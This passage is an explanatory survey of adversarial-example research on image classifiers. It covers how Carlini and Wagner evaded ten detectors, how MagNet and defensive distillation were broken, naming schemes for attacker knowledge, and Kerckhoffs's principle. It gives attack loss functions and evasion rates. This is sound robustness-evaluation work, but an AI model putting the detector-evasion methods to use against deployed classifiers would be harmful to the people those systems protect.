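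The oblivious attack had failed and the informed one had succeeded, so Carlini and Wagner ran the limited-knowledge test. They split the training images in half and trained a protected network on each half. The attacker had full access to one network and tried to fool the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 5.3. Between two unprotected networks trained on the same split, it also succeeded 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 5.1.

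The distortion of 5.3 should therefore be compared with 5.1, not 2.05, because transfer requires extra distortion even without a defense. The detector added only 4%. Since the detector is part of the classifier here, this attacker has access to neither. He has less access to the classifier than the oblivious attacker had, so the two differ in more than their awareness of the defense, and the ordering argument does not apply to them directly.

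### Combining a classifier and a detector

Zhitao Gong and colleagues trained a similar detector as a separate network. The attacker then has two outputs to control, and Carlini and Wagner merged them into one function. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's raw score for label $i$ out of $N$. Let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's raw score, which is positive when it judges the image adversarial. The combined function $G$ has $N+1$ outputs:

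$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N \\ \left(Z_D(x)+1\right)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{if } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra output is 1.5 × 8 = 12, so $G$ labels the image "adversarial". If the detector's score is −0.5, the extra output is 0.5 × 8 = 4, so $G$ returns the classifier's top label. This assumes that the highest raw score is positive. If $G$ assigns an image to the attacker's target label, then the classifier has misclassified the image as that label and the detector has not flagged it.

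The attack on $G$ evaded Gong's detector every time on MNIST, with an average distortion of 2.31. Many other functions would give each image the same top class as $G$. Carlini and Wagner chose $G$ because it is close to linear in the raw scores, so a single value of their attack's constant $c$ works throughout the search.

### A detector that failed against a stronger oblivious attack

The detector of Metzen and colleagues takes the activity of the classifier's inner layers as its input instead of the image. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it detects 99% of adversarial images from two simple attacks: the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, which changes only a small number of pixels. When the attacker, still oblivious, used Carlini and Wagner's own attack, the best detector they could train caught 81% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 28% of natural ones.

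That false-positive rate would make the detector nearly useless in practice. If 1% of images were adversarial, about 97% of alarms would be false. Both results come from oblivious attackers and only the attack algorithm changed, so the attacker's awareness doesn't determine how hard a test is.

The 81% may understate what the detector can do, since Carlini and Wagner found it very difficult to train and sensitive to its settings. The informed attack gave a clearer result. Using the combined function $G$ on CIFAR-10, they produced images that fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The average distortion rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals. In a split-data test on MNIST, where the attacker knew the classifier, 84% of the examples made against one detector also evaded the other. Raising the distortion by a further 28% increased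 this to 98%.

Metzen and colleagues themselves tested an informed attacker, who could beat their basic detector. They then trained a second version on fresh examples from the joint attack, with $\sigma$ chosen at random each time. Its accuracy stayed above 70% for every value of $\sigma$, where 50% is chance, but they tested it only against the kind of attack it had trained on. Carlini and Wagner describe training on examples made in advance, which matches the basic detector, so their results do not show how well the second version would do.

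### A poor attack on the dropout detector

Reuben Feinman and colleagues based a detector on dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units and is normally used only in training. They left it on and ran each image through the network many times. The idea was that a natural image would get the same label every time, while an adversarial one would not. If $F_r(x)$ is the list of label probabilities on run $r$, the detector computes

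$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\left\|F_r(x)\right\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\right\|^2$$

which is the variance of the probabilities, added up over the labels. If all $L$ runs agree exactly, $U$ is zero. If a two-label network is certain of one label in half the runs and of the other label in the rest, $U$ is 0.5. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and, in their test on simple attacks, rejected any image with $U$ above 0.02.

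The detector caught 75% of adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when an oblivious attacker used Carlini and Wagner's strong attack. Carlini and Wagner then built a combined function as before, with $U$ minus its threshold in place of the detector's raw score. An attacker using this function knew everything about the defense, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. An evaluator who stopped there could have reported that the defense withstood most attacks by a fully informed attacker.

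The fault lay in the loss. $U$ depends on probabilities rather than raw scores, so no single constant suits the whole search.

For the second attempt, Carlini and Wagner left $U$ out of the loss altogether. They drew $K$ fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and minimized the sum of their margin losses:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

An image that gets the target label from every copy will probably get it from new random copies too. The runs then agree, so $U$ stays low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, with no change to the attacker's knowledge, the network or the detector. Averaging an attack over random choices later became a general method called expectation over transformation.

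Evading the dropout detector did require larger changes to the images. Average distortion on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained invisible. The attacker knows the network's weights but not which units will be off when the defender runs it, so his image has to work on many slightly different networks. That is almost the same task as attacking a network he has never seen. In the split-data test on MNIST, 90% of the examples transferred without adjustment, and 98% did after a 15% increase in distortion.

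Carlini and Wagner counted this small gap in the defense's favor because full knowledge had helped the attacker so little. They called the defense the only one of the ten they had not completely broken, and considered randomness the most promising direction for further work.

### The overall result

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors believed even against an oblivious attacker who used a strong attack. Against attacks designed for them, five added no robustness and three added a little. Carlini and Wagner say the other two helped only on simple datasets, but this is hard to reconcile with their dropout result, since the fivefold increase was on CIFAR-10, the harder of the two datasets.

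Several of the detectors failed because they relied on an incidental feature of the dataset. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had found that adversarial digits depend unusually heavily on the last principal components, those that explain the least variation. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels of MNIST images, which are almost always black in natural images and slightly brighter in adversarial ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. On MNIST, an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it by changing only the earlier components.

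Another detector, which compares a network's internal representation of an image with those of training images, worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it rated the adversarial image as more typical of its label than the original in 80% of cases.

Blurring an image by replacing each pixel with the average of its 3-by-3 neighborhood undid 80% of the oblivious attacker's low-confidence adversarial examples. But this averaging is one more layer at the front of the network, so an attacker who knows about it can add the layer to his own copy and run the usual attack. Carlini and Wagner found that this attack needed no extra distortion.

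Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the code was unavailable, and a poor reconstruction could make a detector look worse than it was. This matters most for results like the 81%, which depend on how well the detector was trained, and less for the informed attacks, which succeeded against nearly every design, often with little extra distortion. Ten failures do not prove that detection is impossible, and Carlini and Wagner claim only that nobody had yet found a property that separates adversarial images from natural ones.

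### Conflicting names for the same attackers

Other researchers use different names for these attackers, and some names refer to different attackers in different papers. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) calls them "defense-unaware" and "defense-aware". Metzen and colleagues call an attacker with access only to the classifier "static" and one who also has access to the detector "dynamic". These terms describe access rather than awareness, since a static attacker may know that there is a detector.

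"Gray-box" is the most misleading term. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, use it for an oblivious attacker, who has the classifier's architecture and parameters but is unaware of the defense. They report that their best defense, which transforms images before classifying them, eliminates 60% of strong gray-box attacks. A reader who knows the term from Meng and Chen would mistake this for a result about an attacker who knows how the defense works. Athalye and colleagues later showed that an attacker who takes the transformations into account can bypass each of them. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) still uses the term for an attacker who is unaware of the defense.

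The term "black-box" is no clearer. *Gradient Similarity* (2018) adopts the three levels of awareness but renames them, and *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) gives two of them other names again.

| Source | Unaware of the defense | Knows the kind of defense, not its parameters | Knows the defense fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | zero-knowledge | limited-knowledge | perfect-knowledge |
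| Meng and Chen | black-box | gray-box | white-box |
| *Gradient Similarity* | grey-box | black-box | white-box |
| *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* | black-box | (not considered) | white-box |

Biggio and Roli's "zero-knowledge" attacker can do little more than query the system. Carlini and Wagner use the same term for an attacker who may have the entire classifier and lacks only the knowledge that it is defended. Biggio and Roli add that the term is an exaggeration even for their own attacker, who knows, for example, that an image classifier takes pixels as input and that an animal classifier learned from pictures of animals.

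Two of the terms have older meanings in other fields. In the theory of online algorithms, which must respond to requests as they arrive, an oblivious adversary may know the whole algorithm but must fix the sequence of requests in advance, without seeing the algorithm's random choices. Carlini and Wagner's perfect-knowledge attacker on the dropout detector is in much the same position, since he knows the whole defense but prepares his image before the random choices are made. In cryptography, "zero-knowledge" describes a kind of proof rather than an attacker. Such a proof convinces the other party that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

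Current taxonomies do not share one vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on predictive models into white-box, gray-box and black-box. Its gray-box examples all involve attackers who lack some knowledge of the model or its data, such as one who knows the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker who has the whole classifier but is unaware of a defense would presumably count as gray-box too, but is not among the examples. The glossary has no entry for "oblivious", "zero-knowledge", "static" or "adaptive". The chapter on generative models classifies attacks by stage of learning, goal and capability, and has no heading for the attacker's knowledge.

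Surveys of detectors have kept the three levels. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) takes them from Carlini and Wagner. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) resolves much of the confusion by using two scales. "White-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" describe only what the attacker knows about the classifier, while "zero", "limited" and "perfect" knowledge describe only what the attacker knows about the detector. On these scales, the attacker whom Guo and colleagues call gray-box has white-box access to the classifier and zero knowledge of the defense. Meng and Chen's gray-box attacker has the same access but limited knowledge of the defense.

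## Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for assuming full knowledge

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about how a defense works except perhaps a small secret, such as a key. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, and researchers cite it when they give a simulated attacker full knowledge of a machine-learning defense. The principle comes from cryptography, so how well it applies to machine learning depends partly on whether a classifier has anything that can serve as a key.

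### The rule in cryptography

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second is that the system must not need secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. The third is that its users can remember the key without written notes and change it at will. He objected to relying on the secrecy of the tables, code books and machines needed to use a cipher, not the secrecy of the key.

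Kerckhoffs's main reason was practical. An army has to give its cipher to many officers, and any engagement involving one of them may expose it, even if nobody is a traitor. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help retake two towns. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighboring countries could copy.

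He exempted short-term correspondence between a few people from the rule. They could use many ingenious tricks, he wrote, that would not work for commanders who share one system indefinitely. He also warned against relying on changes of key, which are hard to carry out during a long campaign. Until the key is changed, an enemy who has worked it out from one message can immediately read all the others.

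Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made Kerckhoffs's principle a mathematical assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He described a cipher as a set of transformations $T_1, \dots, T_m$. The key selects one of them, $T_i$, with probability $p_i$, to turn the message $M$ into the ciphertext $E = T_i M$. He assumed that the enemy knows all the transformations and their probabilities, and lacks only the value of $i$.

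Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know which system they face, and gave two answers. First, this uncertainty can count as part of the key. If the enemy cannot tell which of three ciphers is in use, the choice among them is the first part of the key. Second, assuming that the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe. It is also realistic in the long run, because the defender must expect the enemy to find out the system.

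Counting an attacker's uncertainty about the defense as part of the key also shows that it may add little security. An attacker who must guess which of eight equally likely defenses protects a classifier faces a three-bit key. Modern ciphers commonly use 128 bits, which gives about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible keys. Even a huge number of keys is not enough if the attacker has a faster method than trying them one by one. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ keys, yet according to Shannon, 50 intercepted letters of English usually leave only one likely message.

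Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, argues that security systems in general should have few secrets, and that these should be easy to replace, because each one is a possible point of failure.

### The rule in machine learning

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) applied the principle to spam filters and network monitors in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They advised designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, just as cryptographers assume that he knows the encryption algorithm. Designers might hide the features, but an attacker can often guess or approximate them. It seemed more reasonable to assume that the training data was secret, since many systems protect user data separately.

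They also warned that a threat model may be too pessimistic if it assumes the attacker has complete knowledge of the algorithm, features and data, since such an attacker can rebuild the classifier and design the best attack on it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues had fewer reservations about this assumption. Their guiding principle is to assume complete knowledge of the defense's inner workings, and they consider it unreasonable to expect the defense algorithm to stay secret even in a black-box threat model.

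The main argument for testing with full knowledge is that it gives an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do, even if real attackers know less. An attacker who knows more can always copy one who knows less, so a designer who prepares for the worst case doesn't have to predict which secrets will leak. Demontis and colleagues test a malware detector against a fully informed attacker to get this bound, although they think a real attacker is unlikely to obtain the detector's trained parameters.

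However, the bound holds only for the best possible attack, and gradient masking can make an evaluator's attack much weaker than that. The bound also works in only one direction, since a defense that fails against a fully informed attacker may still stop an outsider if its secrets are good enough.

### What could serve as the key

Carlini and colleagues accept that a defense may keep a small amount of information secret, provided the defender can efficiently generate a new secret if the old one leaks and an attacker cannot learn anything about the secret by querying the system.

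With classifiers there is a further problem, which is that the attacker may not need the secret. Suppose the defender uses version $k$ of a classifier with probability $p_k$. An attacker who knows the versions and the probabilities, but not the choice, can look for the altered input $x'$ with the best overall chance of success:

$$\max_{x'} \sum_k p_k \cdot \mathbf{1}[x' \text{ fools version } k]$$

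The bracket equals 1 if the input fools that version and 0 otherwise. Keeping the choice of version secret protects the classifier only if this maximum is small. For a 128-bit cipher, a single guess at the key succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$. But a single image may fool most versions of a classifier, because adversarial examples often transfer between models.

| Secret | Can the attacker predict it? | Can the defender replace it? | Can the attacker extract it or do without it? |
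|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher key | No, if it is random | Yes, at almost no cost | Not if the cipher is good |
| Weights | Not exactly | Yes, by retraining | Often, with a substitute model |
| Training data | In part | Rarely | Often, with similar data |
| Random draws at test time | No | Yes, at every query | Often, by attacking the average |
| Fixed secret transformation | No, if it is random | Depends on the design | Sometimes, through queries |

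Retraining a network changes its weights but may barely change its behavior. Huang and colleagues noted that many random starting values may lead to the same decisions. An attacker can also learn about the weights by querying the model, as Lowd and Meek showed for linear filters, or use the answers to train a substitute. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovered the complete final layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, but not their other layers, through the ordinary paid interface for less than $20.

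Training data are harder to replace than weights, because a company cannot swap its customers' past emails for new ones. Hiding the training data also helps little if the attacker can collect similar data. Šrndić and Laskov's attack on PDFrate, for example, worked almost as well without the real training files.

Random draws at test time come closest to a real key, because the defender makes new ones for every input and an attacker who knows their distribution still can't predict them. Carlini and colleagues accept such randomness as consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. But the attacker can search for an image that works for most draws, as Carlini and Wagner did against the dropout detector. The attacker may also be able to submit the same image repeatedly. If an image fools the classifier on 30% of draws, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about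 97%.

An attacker has time to study a transformation that is fixed. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defender who adds the same secret list of numbers to every output. If the attacker knows that the scores for an image should be 3.0 and 1.0 but receives 3.4 and 0.8, he can subtract to find the secret numbers, 0.4 and −0.2. More complicated transformations may be harder to recover. Athalye and colleagues note that one defense they broke, which rebuilds an image from patches of clean images, may be stronger if the attacker lacks full details of the process.

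They also list what a defender might reveal or keep secret:

- the model's architecture and weights
- the training algorithm and training data
- the randomness at test time, either the values drawn or only their distribution
- if the weights are secret, whether the attacker may query the model, and whether he then sees raw scores or only the top label

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" argues that a compelling threat model must at least grant the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries. A defender can therefore try to hide the weights, the training data and the random draws, but not the method.

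Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time. They argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes a single second. Cryptographers do rely on limits to computing, and Kerckhoffs asked only that a cipher be unbreakable in practice. But each extra bit in a cipher key doubles the time needed to try every key, so a defender can make the search impractically long, whereas a tenfold delay would stop hardly anyone.

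### MagNet's random choice of autoencoder

MagNet, which passes images through an autoencoder before classifying them, was an explicit attempt to give a classifier something like a cipher key. Meng and Chen thought an attacker who knew all the parameters would be very difficult to stop, because any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples. They proposed training a collection of autoencoders and picking one at random for each session or even each image. The attacker would know how they had trained the collection but not the parameters, and they hoped he would therefore need an image that worked against every autoencoder in it.

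They trained the autoencoders $a_1, \dots, a_n$ together to make them differ, by minimizing

$$\sum_{i} \mathrm{MSE}(x, a_i(x)) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{i} \mathrm{MSE}(a_i(x), \bar a(x))$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between two images and $\bar a(x)$ is the average of all the outputs. The first sum penalizes poor copies of the original image. The second rewards each autoencoder for departing from the average, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the reward.

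Meng and Chen tested eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10. They made adversarial images against one autoencoder and tried them on all eight. Accuracy was almost zero when MagNet used the autoencoder that they had attacked and between 90% and 95% when it used any other. With a random choice it was 80% to 82%, which is just the average of the eight results. For the first autoencoder the calculation is

$$\tfrac{1}{8} \times 0\% + \tfrac{7}{8} \times 92.7\% \approx 81.1\%$$

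By the same arithmetic, a collection of 100 autoencoders would score about 92%. Neither figure measures how MagNet would do against an image designed to fool the whole collection, although the defense depended on such images being hard to find. The test images were also unlikely to transfer, because Meng and Chen had set the Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence parameter $\kappa$ to zero, so the images barely crossed the decision boundary. They chose zero because they had removed MagNet's detectors, which the standard attack could not handle, and without detectors MagNet cannot reject high-confidence adversarial images.

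Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tried the missing attack. They did not use the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own, different from the 16 on the defender's side, and looked for a small change $\delta$ that worked against all 32:

$$\text{minimize} \quad \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x+\delta)\big) + d \sum_j \max\big(D_j(x+\delta) - \tau_j,\, 0\big)$$

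Here $R_j(x+\delta)$ is the altered image after it has passed through autoencoder $j$, and $\ell$ is the margin loss, which falls as the target label's score rises relative to the other labels' scores. $D_j$ is a detector's score, and $\tau_j$ is the threshold above which that detector rejects an image. A search sets the constants $c$ and $d$. Carlini and Wagner made their own detectors stricter than the real ones, rejecting 1% of ordinary images instead of 0.1%. An image that passed the strict detectors could therefore score somewhat worse on the real ones and still pass.

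| Dataset | Average distortion, no defense | Average distortion, MagNet | Success against MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 100% |

Every attack had to produce a particular wrong label chosen at random. This is harder than causing any error, which was all Meng and Chen's test required. The published MagNet code covered only MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 result has the weakness of relying on a reconstruction.

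The random choice gave almost no protection, since one image could fool nearly every version. This is probably because every autoencoder has to reproduce ordinary images accurately, which leaves them little room to differ near those images. MagNet did force the attacker to make changes that were 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10, but secrecy may not be the reason. When Carlini and Wagner attacked APE-GAN, a similar defense, with full access to the network that cleans its images, they needed changes that were 6% larger on MNIST and 67% larger on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the two defenses differ in design, but it gives no clear evidence that hiding MagNet's parameters helped.

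Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers who rely on keeping parameters secret train a copy of their defense and attack the copy. Transferring adversarial examples from an undefended classifier is a weaker test, and real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to it.

### Objections from practice

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written partly by researchers at Meta and Norton, argues that academic threat models have diverged from real attacks. In the few recorded cases, attackers mostly guessed or followed rough rules of thumb. A deployed classifier is also only one part of a larger system whose design outsiders don't know, and some inputs never reach the classifier.

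In what they call an invisible system, ordinary users cannot readily see how the system operates. A spammer may not find out whether, when or why the system reacted to his post. Any feedback may arrive late, and other systems may have influenced it. Such an attacker lacks the query access that Athalye and colleagues consider part of the minimum, and would struggle to train a substitute model or run Lowd and Meek's search.

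Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not computing an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when more common attacks already get past its detectors. On this view, security measures exist to raise the attacker's costs, so a secret can be worth keeping even if a determined attacker could get around it.

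Partial-knowledge models try to describe such attackers more precisely. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) use four scales, whose initials give the FAIL model its name: the features the attacker knows, his knowledge of the algorithm, the training instances he has, and his leverage, meaning the features he can change. Leverage needs its own scale because an attacker can't always change a feature he knows, as Šrndić and Laskov found with PDFrate. Suciu and colleagues found that an existing evasion attack became less effective when they restricted the attacker on these scales.

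Huang and colleagues had already shown how such a model can inform a designer. They studied a detector of network attacks and an attacker who sends junk traffic while the detector is training, so that it will miss a later attack. An attacker who could see the traffic on only one link raised his success rate from about 4% to 28% by increasing average traffic by 10%. To find the limits of the method, they also tested an attacker who knew all present and future traffic, which they called impossible in practice. That test shows a designer how much worse the damage could get, although the restricted attacker gives a better idea of the likely damage.

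However, an attacker can do serious harm with little knowledge. In the same paper, an attacker who knew only the language of the victim's email could make a spam filter unusable by sending messages full of dictionary words for it to train on. Companies also do not always keep their models secret. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 41% of the mobile apps that used machine learning did not protect their models at all.

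Objections about realism are strongest when a company is deciding which threats to spend money on, and weaker as a reason to test a proposed defense only against uninformed attackers. If criminals don't compute gradients because easier methods work, their behavior doesn't show that the defense would stop them if they did. Publishing a defense also reveals its method, so at most its parameters, data and random draws can remain secret.

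Kerckhoffs distinguished between a brief private exchange and a shared, long-lived system, and the same distinction applies to machine-learning defenses. A filter that one company runs privately and changes every week can benefit from secrecy for as long as each version lasts. A published defense that many companies adopt is more like an army's cipher, which many people share and use for a long time.

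## Gradient masking and the failure of defensive distillation

In 2015 the inventors of defensive distillation attacked their own defense with full access and almost always failed. A small change to the attack later exposed the classifier's errors. Some of the same researchers went on to name the problem gradient masking.

### Training at a high temperature

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation to compress networks, by training a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, gave both networks the same design and used the method as a defense. It relies on a setting called the temperature, $T$, which divides the raw scores before the softmax:

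$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. For example, two labels with scores of 5 and 0 get probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7% at temperature 1, but 51.2% and 48.8% at temperature 100.

The defender proceeds in four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
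2. Run the training images through it at the same temperature and record the probabilities, known as soft labels.
3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and deploy the second network.

A soft label contains more information than an ordinary one. A badly written 7 might be labeled 60% "7" and 40% "1", and the second network can learn from this that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues expected the extra information to keep the network from fitting its training images too tightly. Its output would then vary smoothly around each image, and an attacker would have to change an image more to fool it.

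They tested the defense with JSMA, the attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. For each of 100 test images, the attack tried to produce each of the nine wrong labels by changing at most 112 input values. The table shows how many of these 900 attempts succeeded.

| Temperature in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
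| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature. Distillation at temperature 1 gave almost no protection, which suggests that the temperature mattered more than the soft labels. But soft labels also carry less information at a low temperature, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects.

Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients that the attack used. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 8 had an average gradient smaller than $10^{-40}$ without distillation, and 7,908 did with distillation at temperature 100. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother and less sensitive to changes in its input.

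### Why the gradient disappeared

A network that trains at temperature 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger than usual, because the softmax divides them by 100. Resetting the temperature to 1 removes the division but leaves the large scores. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that on MNIST the absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

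With only two labels, it is easy to calculate what this does to the gradient. Let $m$ be the margin, the correct label's score minus the other label's. The cross-entropy loss and its slope are

$$L = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right), \qquad \left|\frac{dL}{dm}\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

A margin of 5 gives a slope of about 0.0067. If distillation raises the margin to 500, the slope is about $10^{-217}$. To get the input gradient, the computer multiplies this slope by the margin's response to each pixel. Distillation also makes that response 100 times larger, but the product is still only about $10^{-215}$ of the usual scale. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the gradient as zero.

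Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, so many of the gradients they counted as smaller than $10^{-40}$ were probably exact zeros. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it works as well with a tiny entry as with a large one, but it leaves a pixel unchanged when its entry is zero.

The decision boundary has not moved, because multiplying every score by 100 does not change which one is highest. Suppose an altered image lowers the margin from 5 to −1 in the original network. In the scaled network it lowers the margin from 500 to −100, and the label is wrong in both. An attacker who divides the scores by 100 gets back the margin of 5 and the slope of 0.0067. (A real distilled network is not an exact multiple of an ordinary one, since the second round of training produces different weights.)

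The flat output around each image is therefore a poor measure of smoothness. The probability of "seven" still has to fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 between a picture of a seven and a picture of a three. If it hardly changes near either picture, it must fall more sharply in between. In the two-label example, the slope at the boundary is 100 times steeper than before. But the attack algorithm starts at the original picture, where the gradient is too small to guide it.

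Papernot and colleagues had supported their defense with a calculation showing that, for fixed scores, raising the temperature makes each probability respond less to each pixel. But training at a high temperature doesn't keep the scores fixed, and the deployed network runs at temperature 1. They suggested that the benefit should survive the reset to temperature 1 because the reset leaves the weights and the ranking of the labels unchanged, but they offered this only as an intuition that needed further analysis. Because the ranking is unchanged, the reset also cannot correct any of the network's errors.

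### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

Papernot and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about distillation. They believed existing attacks were already close to optimal for any model, and saw no clear way for the attacker to use this knowledge.

Carlini and Wagner found one by asking why JSMA had failed. The published version of JSMA chooses pixels by their effect on the raw scores, but Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner that they had used the probabilities when attacking distilled networks. Neither choice works well, because the gradient of the probabilities vanishes, for the reason above, and using raw scores gives equal weight to all changes of the same size. This second fault gets worse as the scores get larger. For example, raising the lowest score from −100 to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero, while lowering the highest from 10 to 0 can change the label.

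Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by $T$, applied the softmax, and used the gradient of the result. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. Since the ten probabilities add up to 1, their rule amounts to choosing the pixel that most increases the target label's probability.

On MNIST at temperature 100, the original attack succeeded 0.45% of the time. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average, or just under 5% of the image. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison is not entirely fair because they adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks. Even so, the comparison provides no evidence that distillation made the network harder to attack.

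In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method. This result added little evidence of robustness, because that method takes one step along the gradient and so, like the earlier attack, fails whenever the gradient is zero.

The following month, Carlini and Wagner published attacks that use raw scores in a margin loss. These attacks succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks, under three different measures of distortion. They were not specific to distillation, so an attacker who had never heard of the defense could have broken it with them. Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation by transfer, using adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence.

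They advised defenders to find out why an attack fails and to look for an argument that nobody can adapt it to beat the defense. If an attack isn't claimed to be optimal, its failure against a defense may reveal only a weakness in the attack.

### How gradient masking got its name

Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, which described the attack on MetaMind's classifier. The term was not in the first version, which appeared in early 2016 as *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*. That version left defenses outside its scope but listed distillation among the earlier proposals that would apply. A systematization of the field from later in 2016 credits the term to the paper, so a revision that year must have added it.

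In the final version, published in 2017, the term "gradient masking" covers defenses that produce a model without useful gradients. The example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. A tiny change to the image almost never affects which training image is most similar, so the output stays constant and the gradient is zero. A larger change can still make a training image with the wrong label the most similar, and an attacker can find such a change using a smoothed version of the classifier or a substitute model.

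To train the substitute, the attacker starts with a small set of images $S_0$ and repeats three steps. He asks the target to label the images, trains a substitute network $F$ on the answers, and then enlarges the set:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \cup \left\{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\right) : x \in S_k\right\}$$

Here $O(x)$ is the target's label for $x$, and $F_{O(x)}$ is the probability the substitute assigns to that label. Each new image differs from an old one by $\lambda$ in every pixel with a nonzero gradient, in a direction that changes the substitute's output quickly. Training on these images helps the substitute approximate the target's decision boundaries. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

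The substitute doesn't have to be accurate. In their attack on MetaMind, Papernot and colleagues also tried starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. This substitute classified fewer than half of the MNIST test images correctly. With changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, about half of the altered test images fooled the substitute, and MetaMind's classifier misclassified 81.62% of those.

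They also tried the method on a nearest-neighbor classifier, before they had a name for the problem. The classifier mislabeled 27.3% of the altered images at a distortion bound of 0.25 and 56.7% at 0.5. An attack can therefore fool a classifier that has no gradient, though it often fails.

In tests on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, the fast gradient sign method failed when applied directly to the distilled networks, but images made with it on a substitute network fooled them at all three temperatures. The substitute attack avoids gradient masking because it uses only the target's labels, not its scores. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change any label, so the attacker gets the same answers with or without the scaling.

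A black-box attacker therefore did better than an evaluator with the weights, but only because the evaluator had chosen a poor attack.

The same pattern appeared in a network that Papernot and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method:

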